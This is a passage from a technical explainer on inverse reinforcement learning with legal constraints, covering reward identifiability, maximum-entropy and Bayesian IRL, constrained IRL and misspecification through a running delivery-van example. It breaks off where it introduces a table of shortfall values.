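# Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Legal and Normative Constraints

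## How a reward is learned from demonstrations, and what a constraint adds

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function (a number for each situation and action, measuring how good it is for the agent) and a computer searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. It appeals to engineers because people can often do a task well without being able to write down the trade-offs they make. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver balances following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and the choice of lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could put a number on each.

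Legal limits make it harder to learn a reward from demonstrations. As a running example, take a delivery driver who makes the same trip every day and can choose between four routes. The driver's private reward for a route is what it is worth to the driver, leaving the law aside. It is 2 for the quickest route, a bus lane closed to delivery vehicles; 1 for a side street; 0 for the main road; and −3 for a footpath closed to vehicles, because it is slow and awkward to drive on. An observer has a log of the driver's trips and wants to use it to program an automated van. If the driver often takes the bus lane, the observer will infer that it is a good route, and the van will take it too. If the driver never takes it, the observer cannot tell from the log alone whether the driver dislikes the bus lane or obeys the sign. Can a reward learned from such logs keep the van within legal limits, and does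 it help to add those limits to the inference as hard rules?

### The model of behaviour

Most work on IRL describes behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (for the driver, the junctions of the town), a set of actions (the available turns), the probability that each action in a given state leads to each next state, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a driver might take the bus lane two days in three and the side street otherwise, or always make the same choice.

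In symbols, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, r(s, a) is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a under the policy. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

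and an optimal policy is one with the highest value available.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1 over an endless horizon. The value of a policy is then the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. It follows that two policies with the same occupancy measure are equally good under every possible reward function. If the driver makes only one decision, which of the four routes to take, the occupancy measure is simply the share of trips on each route.

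### From behaviour back to a reward

Stuart Russell posed IRL as a machine learning problem in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use his definition, in which an observer must find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover a cost function from optimal control, and to economists of the 1970s who inferred utility from choices.

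Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem into procedures a computer can run. They first characterised all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. These functions satisfy a list of inequalities, which require the demonstrator's action in every state to lead to at least as much expected discounted reward as any alternative. For a driver who always takes the bus lane, the rewards 2, 1, 0 and −3 satisfy the inequalities, and the rewards 100, 0, 0 and 0 do too. A reward of zero for everything also satisfies them, because it makes every policy optimal.

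Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. They proposed picking the reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives by as much as possible, which a linear program (a standard, fast kind of optimisation) can find. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this driver's reward is 1 for the bus lane and −1 for each of the other three routes. The side street therefore gets the same reward as the footpath, although a log of bus-lane trips holds no evidence for or against that equal ranking. Three later methods handle the many candidate rewards differently.

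### Matching feature averages

Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the demonstrator's performance rather than find the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, such as the lane a car is in or whether it has just hit something. This is written r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features, each between 0 and 1, and w is the unknown list of weights. A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the discounted sums of each feature along a trajectory, averaged over trajectories. The policy's value is then w · μ(π). If a learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its value is also within ε of the demonstrator's for any weights whose absolute values add up to 1 or less, so the learner doesn't need to find w.

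The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms it by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a collection, and looks for new weights under which the demonstrator still outperforms every policy in the collection. It stops when no weights give a margin above ε. At that point, a suitable random mixture of the collected policies performs about as well as the demonstrator. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this guarantee depends on the number of features, not the number of states, and quadruples each time the permitted error halves.

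Feature matching does not test whether a demonstrator deserves imitation, so the guarantee holds for bad drivers as well as good ones. In Abbeel and Ng's 2004 simulator experiment, one of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including one that involved hitting as many other cars as possible. The learned policy reproduced that style, with a positive weight on collisions (0.234), where the careful style had produced a negative one (−0.077). Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score against, so they judged the results by watching them and comparing feature averages, but the point about imitation does not depend on precise scoring.

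### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of behaviour produce the same feature averages. Suppose that the only feature is time saved against the main road, at 2 for the bus lane, 1 for the side street, 0 for the main road and −3 for the footpath, and that the driver's log averages 1.55. Taking the bus lane on about 78% of trips and the main road on the rest gives that average. So does taking the bus lane on 55% and the side street on the rest. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow and so adds no preference beyond them. In an environment without randomness, this principle leads to a single formula:

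P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z.

Here τ is a trajectory, r(τ) is its total reward, and Z is the sum of exp(r) over all available trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The exponentials for the four routes are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.05, which sum to 11.16. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.66 for the bus lane, 0.24 for the side street, 0.09 for the main road and 0.004 for the footpath. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's exponential by about 2.7. A demonstrator who chooses this way, usually picking good actions and occasionally poor ones, is called noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational).

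Learning means adjusting the weights until the averages the formula predicts match those in the log. With a weight of 0 on time saved, all four routes are equally likely and the predicted average is 0, below the log's 1.55, so the weight must increase. At a weight of 2 the prediction is 1.85, which is too high. At 1 it is 1.55, and the search ends with the rewards 2, 1, 0 and −3. In environments without randomness the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not the best overall.

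Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles and a network of over 300,000 road segments. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival IRL model. The margin over that rival is small, though they report it as statistically significant. For legal purposes, the choice of features matters more. The 22 features counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by direction and sharpness. None marked a lane or a turn as illegal, so any forbidden left turn in the records would have counted in favour of left turns.

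The meaning of the randomness in the formula is debatable. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) treats drivers as always choosing the best route, for reasons the observer only partly sees, and derives maximum-entropy IRL as a special case. Under this interpretation, a single trip down the bus lane need not be a mistake, because the driver may have had a permit that day that was not recorded in the log.

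When an action can lead to several states, the 2008 method relies on an approximation that, Cao and colleagues argue, amounts to assuming the demonstrator ignores the future. Later methods, which Liu and colleagues survey, instead use causal entropy, which measures the randomness of each choice when the agent makes it and leaves out the randomness of the environment.

### Bayesian inference

Ramachandran and Amir infer a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single reward. They start with a prior, which gives the probability of each candidate reward function before any data are observed, and update it by Bayes' theorem on every observed action. The likelihood of an action is proportional to exp(α Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and α measures the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's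 judgement.

Suppose the observer starts with two equally likely candidates, the reward function above and an alternative that differs only in giving the bus lane a reward of 0. With α = 1, a log of two bus-lane trips and one side-street trip has a probability of 0.107 under the original function and 0.025 under the alternative. Seeing this log therefore raises the observer's probability for the original function from 50% to 81%.

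Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the average of the candidate rewards has the smallest expected loss. The bus lane's average reward is 1.62 and the side street's is 1, so the van takes the bus lane. This calculation accounts for uncertainty about what the driver wants, but it doesn't include the lane's closure unless somebody builds that into the prior or the model of the town.

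Scoring single actions instead of whole routes also changes the predictions for longer trips. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their formula scores whole routes and assigns each a probability of one third. A formula that scores single actions assigns one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the other two, although the driver has no reason to prefer the separate route.

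### Why not copy the actions?

An observer who only wants the van to drive like the driver could skip the reward and use behaviour cloning, in which a program learns a direct mapping from situations to actions. Liu and colleagues point to two weaknesses. A small error can take the copy into a situation that the demonstrator never faced, where its next choice is worse, and the errors build up. A copied policy also carries over badly to an environment that works differently. For example, if roadworks close the side street, a table of route shares doesn't show where those trips should go. With a learned reward, applying the maximum-entropy formula to the three remaining routes gives probabilities of 0.88 for the bus lane and 0.12 for the main road.

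On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, Abbeel and Ng compared their method with a program that repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere. Their method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations. The test favoured their method because the true reward was a weighted sum of the features the algorithm received.

This ability to carry over to new places is the main argument for IRL, but it also creates a legal problem. A clone of a lawful driver repeats only lawful actions, at least in the situations that the log covers. A reward learned from the same driver in a town without bus lanes would favour quick roads and include no penalty for driving in bus lanes. A planner that maximises that reward in a town with bus lanes will use them where they are quicker.

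### What a constraint adds

A constraint keeps the rule apart from the reward. A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions c(s, a) and a limit ε for each. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward, but only among policies that satisfy

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε.

Let each of the driver's trips cost 1 on the bus lane or the footpath and 0 on the other two routes. With ε = 0 the constraint is hard. Costs are never negative, so they can average zero only if every trip costs zero, which rules out the bus lane and the footpath. With ε = 0.1 the constraint is soft, and an average of one trip in ten may break the rule. The table gives the choices of a noisily rational driver in each case.

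| Route | Private reward | No constraint | Hard constraint (ε = 0) | Soft constraint (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lane (closed) | 2 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.099 |
| Side street | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Main road | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Footpath (closed) | −3 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.0007 |

The hard column comes from removing the closed routes and sharing the probability between the two that remain. The soft column comes from subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of both closed routes and raising the penalty until they take up only a tenth of all trips, which happens at 2.89. Liu and colleagues give the general result that an agent under a soft constraint behaves like an unconstrained agent whose reward is r − λc, where the Lagrange multiplier λ corresponds to the penalty.

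A hard constraint is the better model of a closed bus lane, since the law does not allow a driver to use the lane on one trip in ten. Soft constraints suit rules about averages, such as a yearly cap on a fleet's emissions. They fit rare disasters badly, because an accident with a cost of 100 on one trip in a thousand also averages 0.1, so a policy that causes it satisfies the limit. Either kind of constraint must also be enforced in the running system, since writing it down does not make the system satisfy it.

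### Known rules and unknown rules

Once the model includes rules, the observer may need to infer the reward or the rules. These are different tasks, but their names are easily confused.

In constrained IRL, the observer knows the constraints and infers the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study this task in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, an observer who has read the road signs sees the driver take the side street on 73% of trips and the main road on 27%. The observer can infer that the side street is worth about 1 more to the driver, because the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1. The sign already explains why the driver never takes the bus lane, so the observer doesn't need to attribute this to the driver's preferences.

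In inverse constraint learning, which many papers call inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the observer usually knows the reward and infers the constraints. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) look for the set of forbidden states and actions that makes the demonstrations most probable. Given the rewards 2, 1, 0 and −3 and no rule, the driver would be expected to take the bus lane on 66% of trips. Ten trips without it would then have a probability of about 2 in 100,000, so a closed lane is a much better explanation. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik and colleagues (2020) extended this formulation from discrete to continuous states and actions. Algorithms of this kind often work in rounds. Each round computes the best policy under the constraints found so far, compares it with the demonstrations,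 and forbids what the policy does but the demonstrators never do.

The two tasks suit different legal material. A bus-lane ban is written down, so an observer who can read it doesn't have to guess it. The gap that drivers leave when they merge on a highway depends on speed, traffic and weather, and Liu and colleagues use it as an example of a rule that is hard to specify in advance. Watching what people avoid may be the only practical way to learn such rules, but people also avoid things for reasons other than the law.

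Learning the reward and the rules together is even harder, because different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues say this is why researchers on inverse constraint learning usually take the reward as given. For example, the soft column of the table fits a driver who values the bus lane at 2 and the footpath at −3 and counts a fine of 2.89 against each. It fits just as well a driver who knows of no rules and values the bus lane at −0.89 and the footpath at −5.89.

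## Why behaviour does not determine the reward

A driver who factors in the fine for using closed routes and a driver who simply dislikes those routes can leave identical logs. Legal rules are only one source of this ambiguity. Even in a town with no signs, many reward functions would fit an endless log that reveals the driver's policy exactly. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true reward. Some of the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect how an automated van drives, but some of it determines whether the van uses the bus lane.

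### Constants and units

If an observer assumes that a driver is optimal, any constant reward, including Ng and Russell's all-zero reward, fits whatever the driver does. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can usually reject a constant reward, because a noisily rational driver with that reward would use the four routes equally often.

Over an infinite horizon with discount factor γ, adding a constant c to a reward function changes the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so comparisons between policies stay the same.

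Multiplying the rewards by a positive number also preserves the optimal policy, but it changes the behaviour of a noisily rational driver. Doubling the rewards of the four routes to 4, 2, 0 and −6 raises the bus lane's share of trips from 66% to 87%. The observer can use this difference only if they know how noisy the driver is, because doubling both the rewards and the noise gives the original shares.

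Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not consider rescaling a problem because it preserves the order of preferences. It becomes a problem when a designer combines the learned reward with a number in other units, such as a fine. Suppose the van's designer subtracts 1.5 for using the bus lane. If the learned rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the lane's reward drops to 0.5 and the van takes the side street. If they are 4, 2 and 0, the lane's reward drops to 2.5 and the van still takes the lane. An optimal driver's log fits both versions equally well. A hard constraint avoids this problem because deleting a route has the same effect whatever the reward's units.

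### Potential shaping

A subtler change to the reward uses a potential φ, which is a single number for each state (and has nothing to do with the feature lists of Abbeel and Ng). The new reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit this transformation to Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies of every MDP.

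The proof is short. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the extra terms add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The γφ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γφ(s₁) from the second, and γ²φ(s₂) and the later terms cancel in the same way, so only γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀) remains after n steps. Because there are finitely many states, φ is bounded and γⁿφ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. The total reward of every trajectory from s₀ therefore changes by −φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

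A two-state example shows how different the two rewards can look. At the depot, a driver can either sort parcels and stay there or leave for town. In town, the only action is delivering, and to keep the arithmetic simple, the driver never leaves. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 at the depot and 10 in town.

| Action | Leads to | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort parcels | Depot | 1 | 1 |
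| Set out | Town | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Deliver | Town | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 1 |

With the original reward, sorting for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and setting out at once is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. With the shaped reward, the values are again 10 and 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, so an optimal driver sets out in both cases. The driver's reasons differ, because the original 18 comes entirely from the deliveries, while half of the shaped 18 is a reward for setting out.

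Suppose roadworks now send the van back to the depot every time it sets out. Under the original reward, the van should sort parcels, because setting out earns nothing. But if the designer stored the shaped reward as one number per state and action, as IRL programs often do, the van collects 9 each time it sets out. This gives a total of 90, against 10 for sorting, so the van keeps setting out forever.

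Storing the reward with its destination would help if the learner had the right entry for setting out and ending up at the depot. The formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 for that entry, and with it the van sorts parcels. But nobody in the original town ever did this, so the log contains no evidence about the entry and a learner can give it any value.

### What a second driver adds

Cao and colleagues ask how much noise in the behaviour helps. Their demonstrator maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, equal to λ times the entropy of each choice. Such an entropy-regularised driver is noisily rational, provided that the value of an action includes the bonuses still to come. They prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and for any function v on the states, exactly one reward function produces π as the optimal policy and v as its value:

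r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

with the sum running over the next states s′. The log fixes the first term, while the observer is free to choose v. The other two terms are potential shaping with φ = −v, averaged over where the action leads. The ambiguity thus amounts to one free number per state.

With the original rewards and λ = 1, the depot driver sets out with probability 0.57. Rewards of −0.86 for sorting, 8.45 for setting out and −1 for delivering lead to the same probability. From this log alone, the observer cannot tell whether the driver's reward for delivering is positive or negative.

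Suppose the observer also has the log of a less patient driver, with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5. Under the original rewards this driver sets out with probability 0.38, and under the alternative rewards with probability 0.99. The second log eliminates the alternative. Cao and colleagues prove the general result: two demonstrators who share a reward, but have different discount factors or live in environments that work differently, determine it up to an added constant if their MDPs are "value-distinguishing". To test this, look for functions w and w̃ on the states that satisfy

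w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action, where the marks on the right denote the second demonstrator. The pair is value-distinguishing if every solution has w or w̃ constant. Each side is an adjustment that one of the two logs cannot reveal, so the condition means that no adjustment, apart from a constant, can escape both.

There is one equation for each state and action and two unknowns for each state, so the condition tends to hold when different actions lead to different places. Any two distinct discount factors satisfy it at the depot, but no pair would if sorting and setting out both led to the town. Cao and colleagues warn that even when the condition holds, near-identical environments make the equations almost redundant, and small errors in the estimated probabilities then cause large errors in the reward.

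A deadline can take the place of the second driver. If the reward stays the same throughout the day and the observer knows what each final position is worth, the driver's choices change as the deadline approaches, which supplies the missing information. Cao and colleagues show that in an environment without randomness, where the driver can stay at the starting point, the day need only be one step longer than the route to the farthest state, or two decisions in the depot example.

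### How much ambiguity a use can tolerate

An observer may not need to know the true reward. To define when the data are sufficient without it, Skalse and colleagues treat both the data and their intended use as functions of the reward. A data source f maps a reward function to what an observer would see with unlimited data, such as the shares of trips on each route. A use g maps a reward function to a result, such as the van's best policy. The data are sufficient for the use if f(r₁) = f(r₂) always implies g(r₁) = g(r₂), because then every reward that fits the data gives the correct result. If the implication fails, two rewards can fit the data equally well but give different results, such as different best policies for the van.

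Skalse and colleagues prove that a noisily rational demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one further change, S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If recipients are at home half the time, a reward of 4 for finding someone in and 0 for finding nobody has the same average as a flat reward of 2 per attempt, so both produce the same policy. An optimal demonstrator's policy narrows down the reward much less, because it shows which actions are best in each state but not how the others compare.

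Comparisons between stretches of trips give more information about the reward. A person repeatedly judges which of two stretches is better, and makes more mistakes when the two are close in value. With unlimited data, these judgements determine every reward except those of impossible transitions. The frequency of mistakes shows how much better one stretch is, whereas a judge who made none would reveal only the order of the stretches.

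*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to the ranking of all policies. Together, the two works support the following answers to whether unlimited data are enough for a given use.

| Data | Best policy, same town | Ranking of all policies, same town | Best policy, altered town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal driver | Yes | No | No |
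| Policy of a noisily rational driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy comparisons of trip stretches | Yes | Yes | Only if no new transition becomes possible |

The ranking matters for legal limits because a rule may forbid the van's first choice. An observer who sees an optimal driver take the bus lane every day learns that it is the best route, but not how the other three compare, and so cannot choose a replacement. The observer can rank all four routes from the log of a noisily rational driver, so the van can take the best route the rules allow.

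The ambiguity is worse in the last column, where the transition probabilities change for some actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any average rewards chosen for those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces exactly those averages and still fits the original demonstrations perfectly. In the delivery example, if recipients in the next town are at home nine times in ten, the reward of 4 or 0 averages 3.6, while the flat reward still averages 2.

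This negative result is compatible with the recovery theorem of Cao and colleagues, which uses two environments and assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. The negative result relies on rewards that also depend on the state the action leads to. Such rewards are hard to exclude in legal settings, where the outcome of an act often matters, for instance whether a careless turn ended in a collision.

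### Goals and irrationality

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the driver turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the policy p(R).

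The driver who always takes the bus lane may be competent and value that route most. The driver may instead have exactly the opposite reward and always pick the worst option, or may take the bus lane out of habit, whatever it is worth, in which case the reward could be anything. Every reward function fits every policy under some planner. Watching the driver in more towns does not determine the reward, because a planner can account for behaviour in those towns too. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that this ambiguity exposes the van to large losses. Whatever the van does, some candidate reward makes its loss at least half of the greatest loss possible.

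Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour cannot separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of an object. Running a planner on its reward yields the policy, so no pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit explanation, which consists of the policy, a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore the reward, is barely more complex than the policy, so it is among the simplest explanations available. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any explanation adds only a few symbols, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

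These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short. One could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but only by building that explanation into the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of a person's biases needs many numbers. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements vary with the order of the questions. This evidence makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, and the argument about opposites doesn't depend on it.

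Modest assumptions about people may be enough to infer the reward from behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann hope. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A traffic court makes one when it presumes that a driver in a bus lane meant to get somewhere faster. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

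A theorem by Skalse and Abate gives this reply some support. Suppose that a demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, but may otherwise make mistakes in any pattern. An observer who wrongly assumes the standard noisily rational formula will still infer a reward with the correct optimal policies, as long as the observer has the right environment and discount factor. The theorem does not cover the perverse driver, the driver who acts purely from habit, or the cases that worried Armstrong and Mindermann, in which people's biases make them choose a worse option more often than the best one.

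### When the model of the driver is wrong

Finding the best policy is not enough when a rule may forbid that policy. Suppose that the true rewards are still 2, 1, 0 and −3, but the driver takes the bus lane on 60% of trips, the familiar main road on 25%, the side street on 14% and the footpath on 1%. The noisily rational formula correctly ranks the bus lane first but wrongly ranks the main road second. A van that follows this ranking and has to stay out of the bus lane will therefore take the main road, even though the side street is better.

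Skalse and Abate prove that this weakness is general. If the observer needs the correct ranking of all policies, the noisily rational and entropy-regularised models are robust only to mistakes about the amount of noise. A model that assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to any mistake, even when the observer needs only the best policy.

Mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are worse. Skalse and Abate measure the gap between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small gap means that maximising one reward can sacrifice little of the other. They show that no matter how small the mistake is, the gap can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, where the two rewards are almost unrelated.

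Two drivers behave identically if their rewards differ only by potential shaping at their true discount factor, so an observer infers the same reward for both. If the observer assumes a different discount factor, under which the two rewards are far apart, the inferred reward must be far off for at least one driver. Even a tiny error in the discount factor is enough, because the potential can be arbitrarily large. With a true factor of 0.9, an assumed factor of 0.901 and a potential of 10,000, 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units of reward no longer cancel. The theorem describes the worst case, and the possible error is smaller if the observer has good grounds for ruling out rewards dominated by such large potentials.

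Skalse and Abate prove a related theorem about small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable with a finite log. Arbitrarily small errors can lead to arbitrarily bad inferences, on the same scale, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. The proof uses rewards very close to zero. A driver who values one street at 0.001 and another at 0 takes the first on 50.025% of trips, so a slight miscount reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such near-indifference may be rare, and that one could require rewards to have a minimum size.

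The usual exponential discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ, is doubtful as a description of people. Behavioural evidence better supports hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. This weight drops steeply at first and then flattens. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later gives 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so it beats going home, worth 0. Once the customer has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

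Customers with the same reward function can handle this reversal differently. A resolute customer sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve one buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees the change of mind and never buys. An observer who assumes optimal choice with exponential discounting, and who knows that going home is worth 0, would have to conclude from the naïve customer's behaviour that paying for the membership has no cost. Similarly, a driver who keeps putting off renewing a permit may look like one who sees no value in having it.

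Knowing the discount function does not solve the problem. Skalse and Abate add noise to the three kinds of customer and assume that the observer knows the correct kind, the noise level and the exact form of discounting. In almost any environment with episodes of bounded length, the behaviour still leaves the reward too ambiguous to yield the right policy for a planner that discounts exponentially, unless the two forms of discounting give the next step the same weight. With k = 1, the customer gives that step a weight of 0.5, so a van that plans with γ = 0.9 is not guaranteed to serve the customer's aims. What happens in this setting when the observer also has the wrong discount function is still an open question.

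### Why a driver stays out of the bus lane

When a driver lawfully stays out of the bus lane, an observer cannot tell from the log alone whether the driver dislikes the lane, fears a fine, has no opportunity to use it, or respects the rule.

An observer can easily overlook that a person had no opportunity to choose an option. Suppose that bollards block the lane and the observer's map omits them. Each further trip on another route then looks like more evidence that the person dislikes the lane, and an observer who fits the maximum-entropy formula will lower the lane's estimated reward without limit. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) found that mistakes about which options a person had can sometimes ruin the inference.

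Drivers who stay out of the lane for different reasons act differently when circumstances change. If the city removes its enforcement camera and the drivers know it, the one who feared the fine starts using the lane, while the one who respects the rule stays out. If the city opens the lane to vans, both use it. The driver who dislikes the lane avoids it in every case, and the driver blocked by bollards enters it only if the city removes them.

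The ambiguity does no harm while the van stays in the original town, with the same camera and bollards, because every explanation keeps it out of the lane, but it does harm when the van moves or the rules change. If the driver was avoiding a fine, and the designer keeps the fine in the reward only where there are cameras, the van will use closed lanes on streets without cameras. If the driver was respecting a rule, but the observer recorded this as disliking one particular lane, the van will avoid that lane even after it becomes legal and will enter a street closed by another rule.

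Ordinary variation in the law can narrow the possibilities, as the second driver did at the depot. For example, many bus lanes operate only at certain hours. A driver who uses the lane in the evening but avoids it in the morning does not dislike the lane itself, and can use it at least in the evening. The log would still look the same whether the driver avoids the lane out of fear of a penalty or respect for the law. To tell these motives apart, an observer needs data from a period when the ban is in force but the driver believes nobody is enforcing it. An observer who already knows the rule does not need to identify the motive, but a binding rule also hides how much the driver values the forbidden routes.

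## Learning a reward when the rules are already known

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines how much of a driver's reward an observer who already knows the traffic rules can recover. It treats an ideal case, in which the rules are correct, the driver obeys them and the observer knows the driver's occupancy measure exactly. Taking the rules into account removes a bias from the inferred reward, but it also means that more rewards fit the driver's log. Unless the observer knows something about the form of the reward, some of these rewards will make a van behave wrongly once the rules change.

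### Looking for lawful improvements

A reward fits a law-abiding driver if no lawful behaviour would do better under it. Constrained IRL turns this test into a search. Let F be the set of occupancy measures that satisfy the rules, and let ρ₀ be the driver's own. Behaviour with occupancy measure ρ has the score

J(ρ, r) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) + H(ρ),

where the sum is its average reward and H(ρ) is the average entropy of its choices. The entropy term makes the best-scoring behaviour noisily rational. The search looks for the reward r that minimises

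max over ρ in F of [ J(ρ, r) − J(ρ₀, r) ].

It can proceed as follows:

1. Propose a reward r.
2. Find the lawful behaviour with the highest score under r.
3. Subtract the driver's score from that score. The difference is the driver's shortfall.
4. Change r so as to reduce the shortfall, and return to step 2.

The shortfall is never negative, because the driver's own behaviour is one of the lawful options. It is zero if and only if no lawful option does better than the driver's behaviour, so the rewards that solve the problem are exactly those for which this is true.

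In each round, the program that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used makes small adjustments to a policy, the reward and a penalty for each rule. It adjusts the policy to score higher on the current reward minus the current penalties. The weight on a reward feature goes up if the driver's average for that feature is higher than the policy's, and down if it is lower. The penalty for a rule goes up while the policy exceeds the limit and comes down, though never below zero, while the policy stays under it.

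All their rules are soft constraints, so a total ban needs separate treatment.

### Two routes and a cap

The smallest example in the paper has a single state and two actions. A driver chooses between the main road, with a reward of 0, and a fast street, with a reward of 2, and holds a permit that allows the fast street on at most 75% of trips. A noisily rational driver would take the fast street on 88% of trips without this limit, but takes it on exactly 75% when the limit applies.

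An observer who doesn't know about the permit applies the usual formula and infers that the fast street is worth ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more than the main road. The true difference is 2. More data would not help, because the observer already knows the shares exactly.

An observer who knows the cap concludes only that the gap is at least 1.10, which is consistent with the true value of 2. With a smaller gap, the driver would take the fast street on fewer than 75% of trips even without a cap. With any gap of 1.10 or more, the driver would take it on 75% of trips, the most the cap allows. The table gives the shortfall for several candidate gaps.

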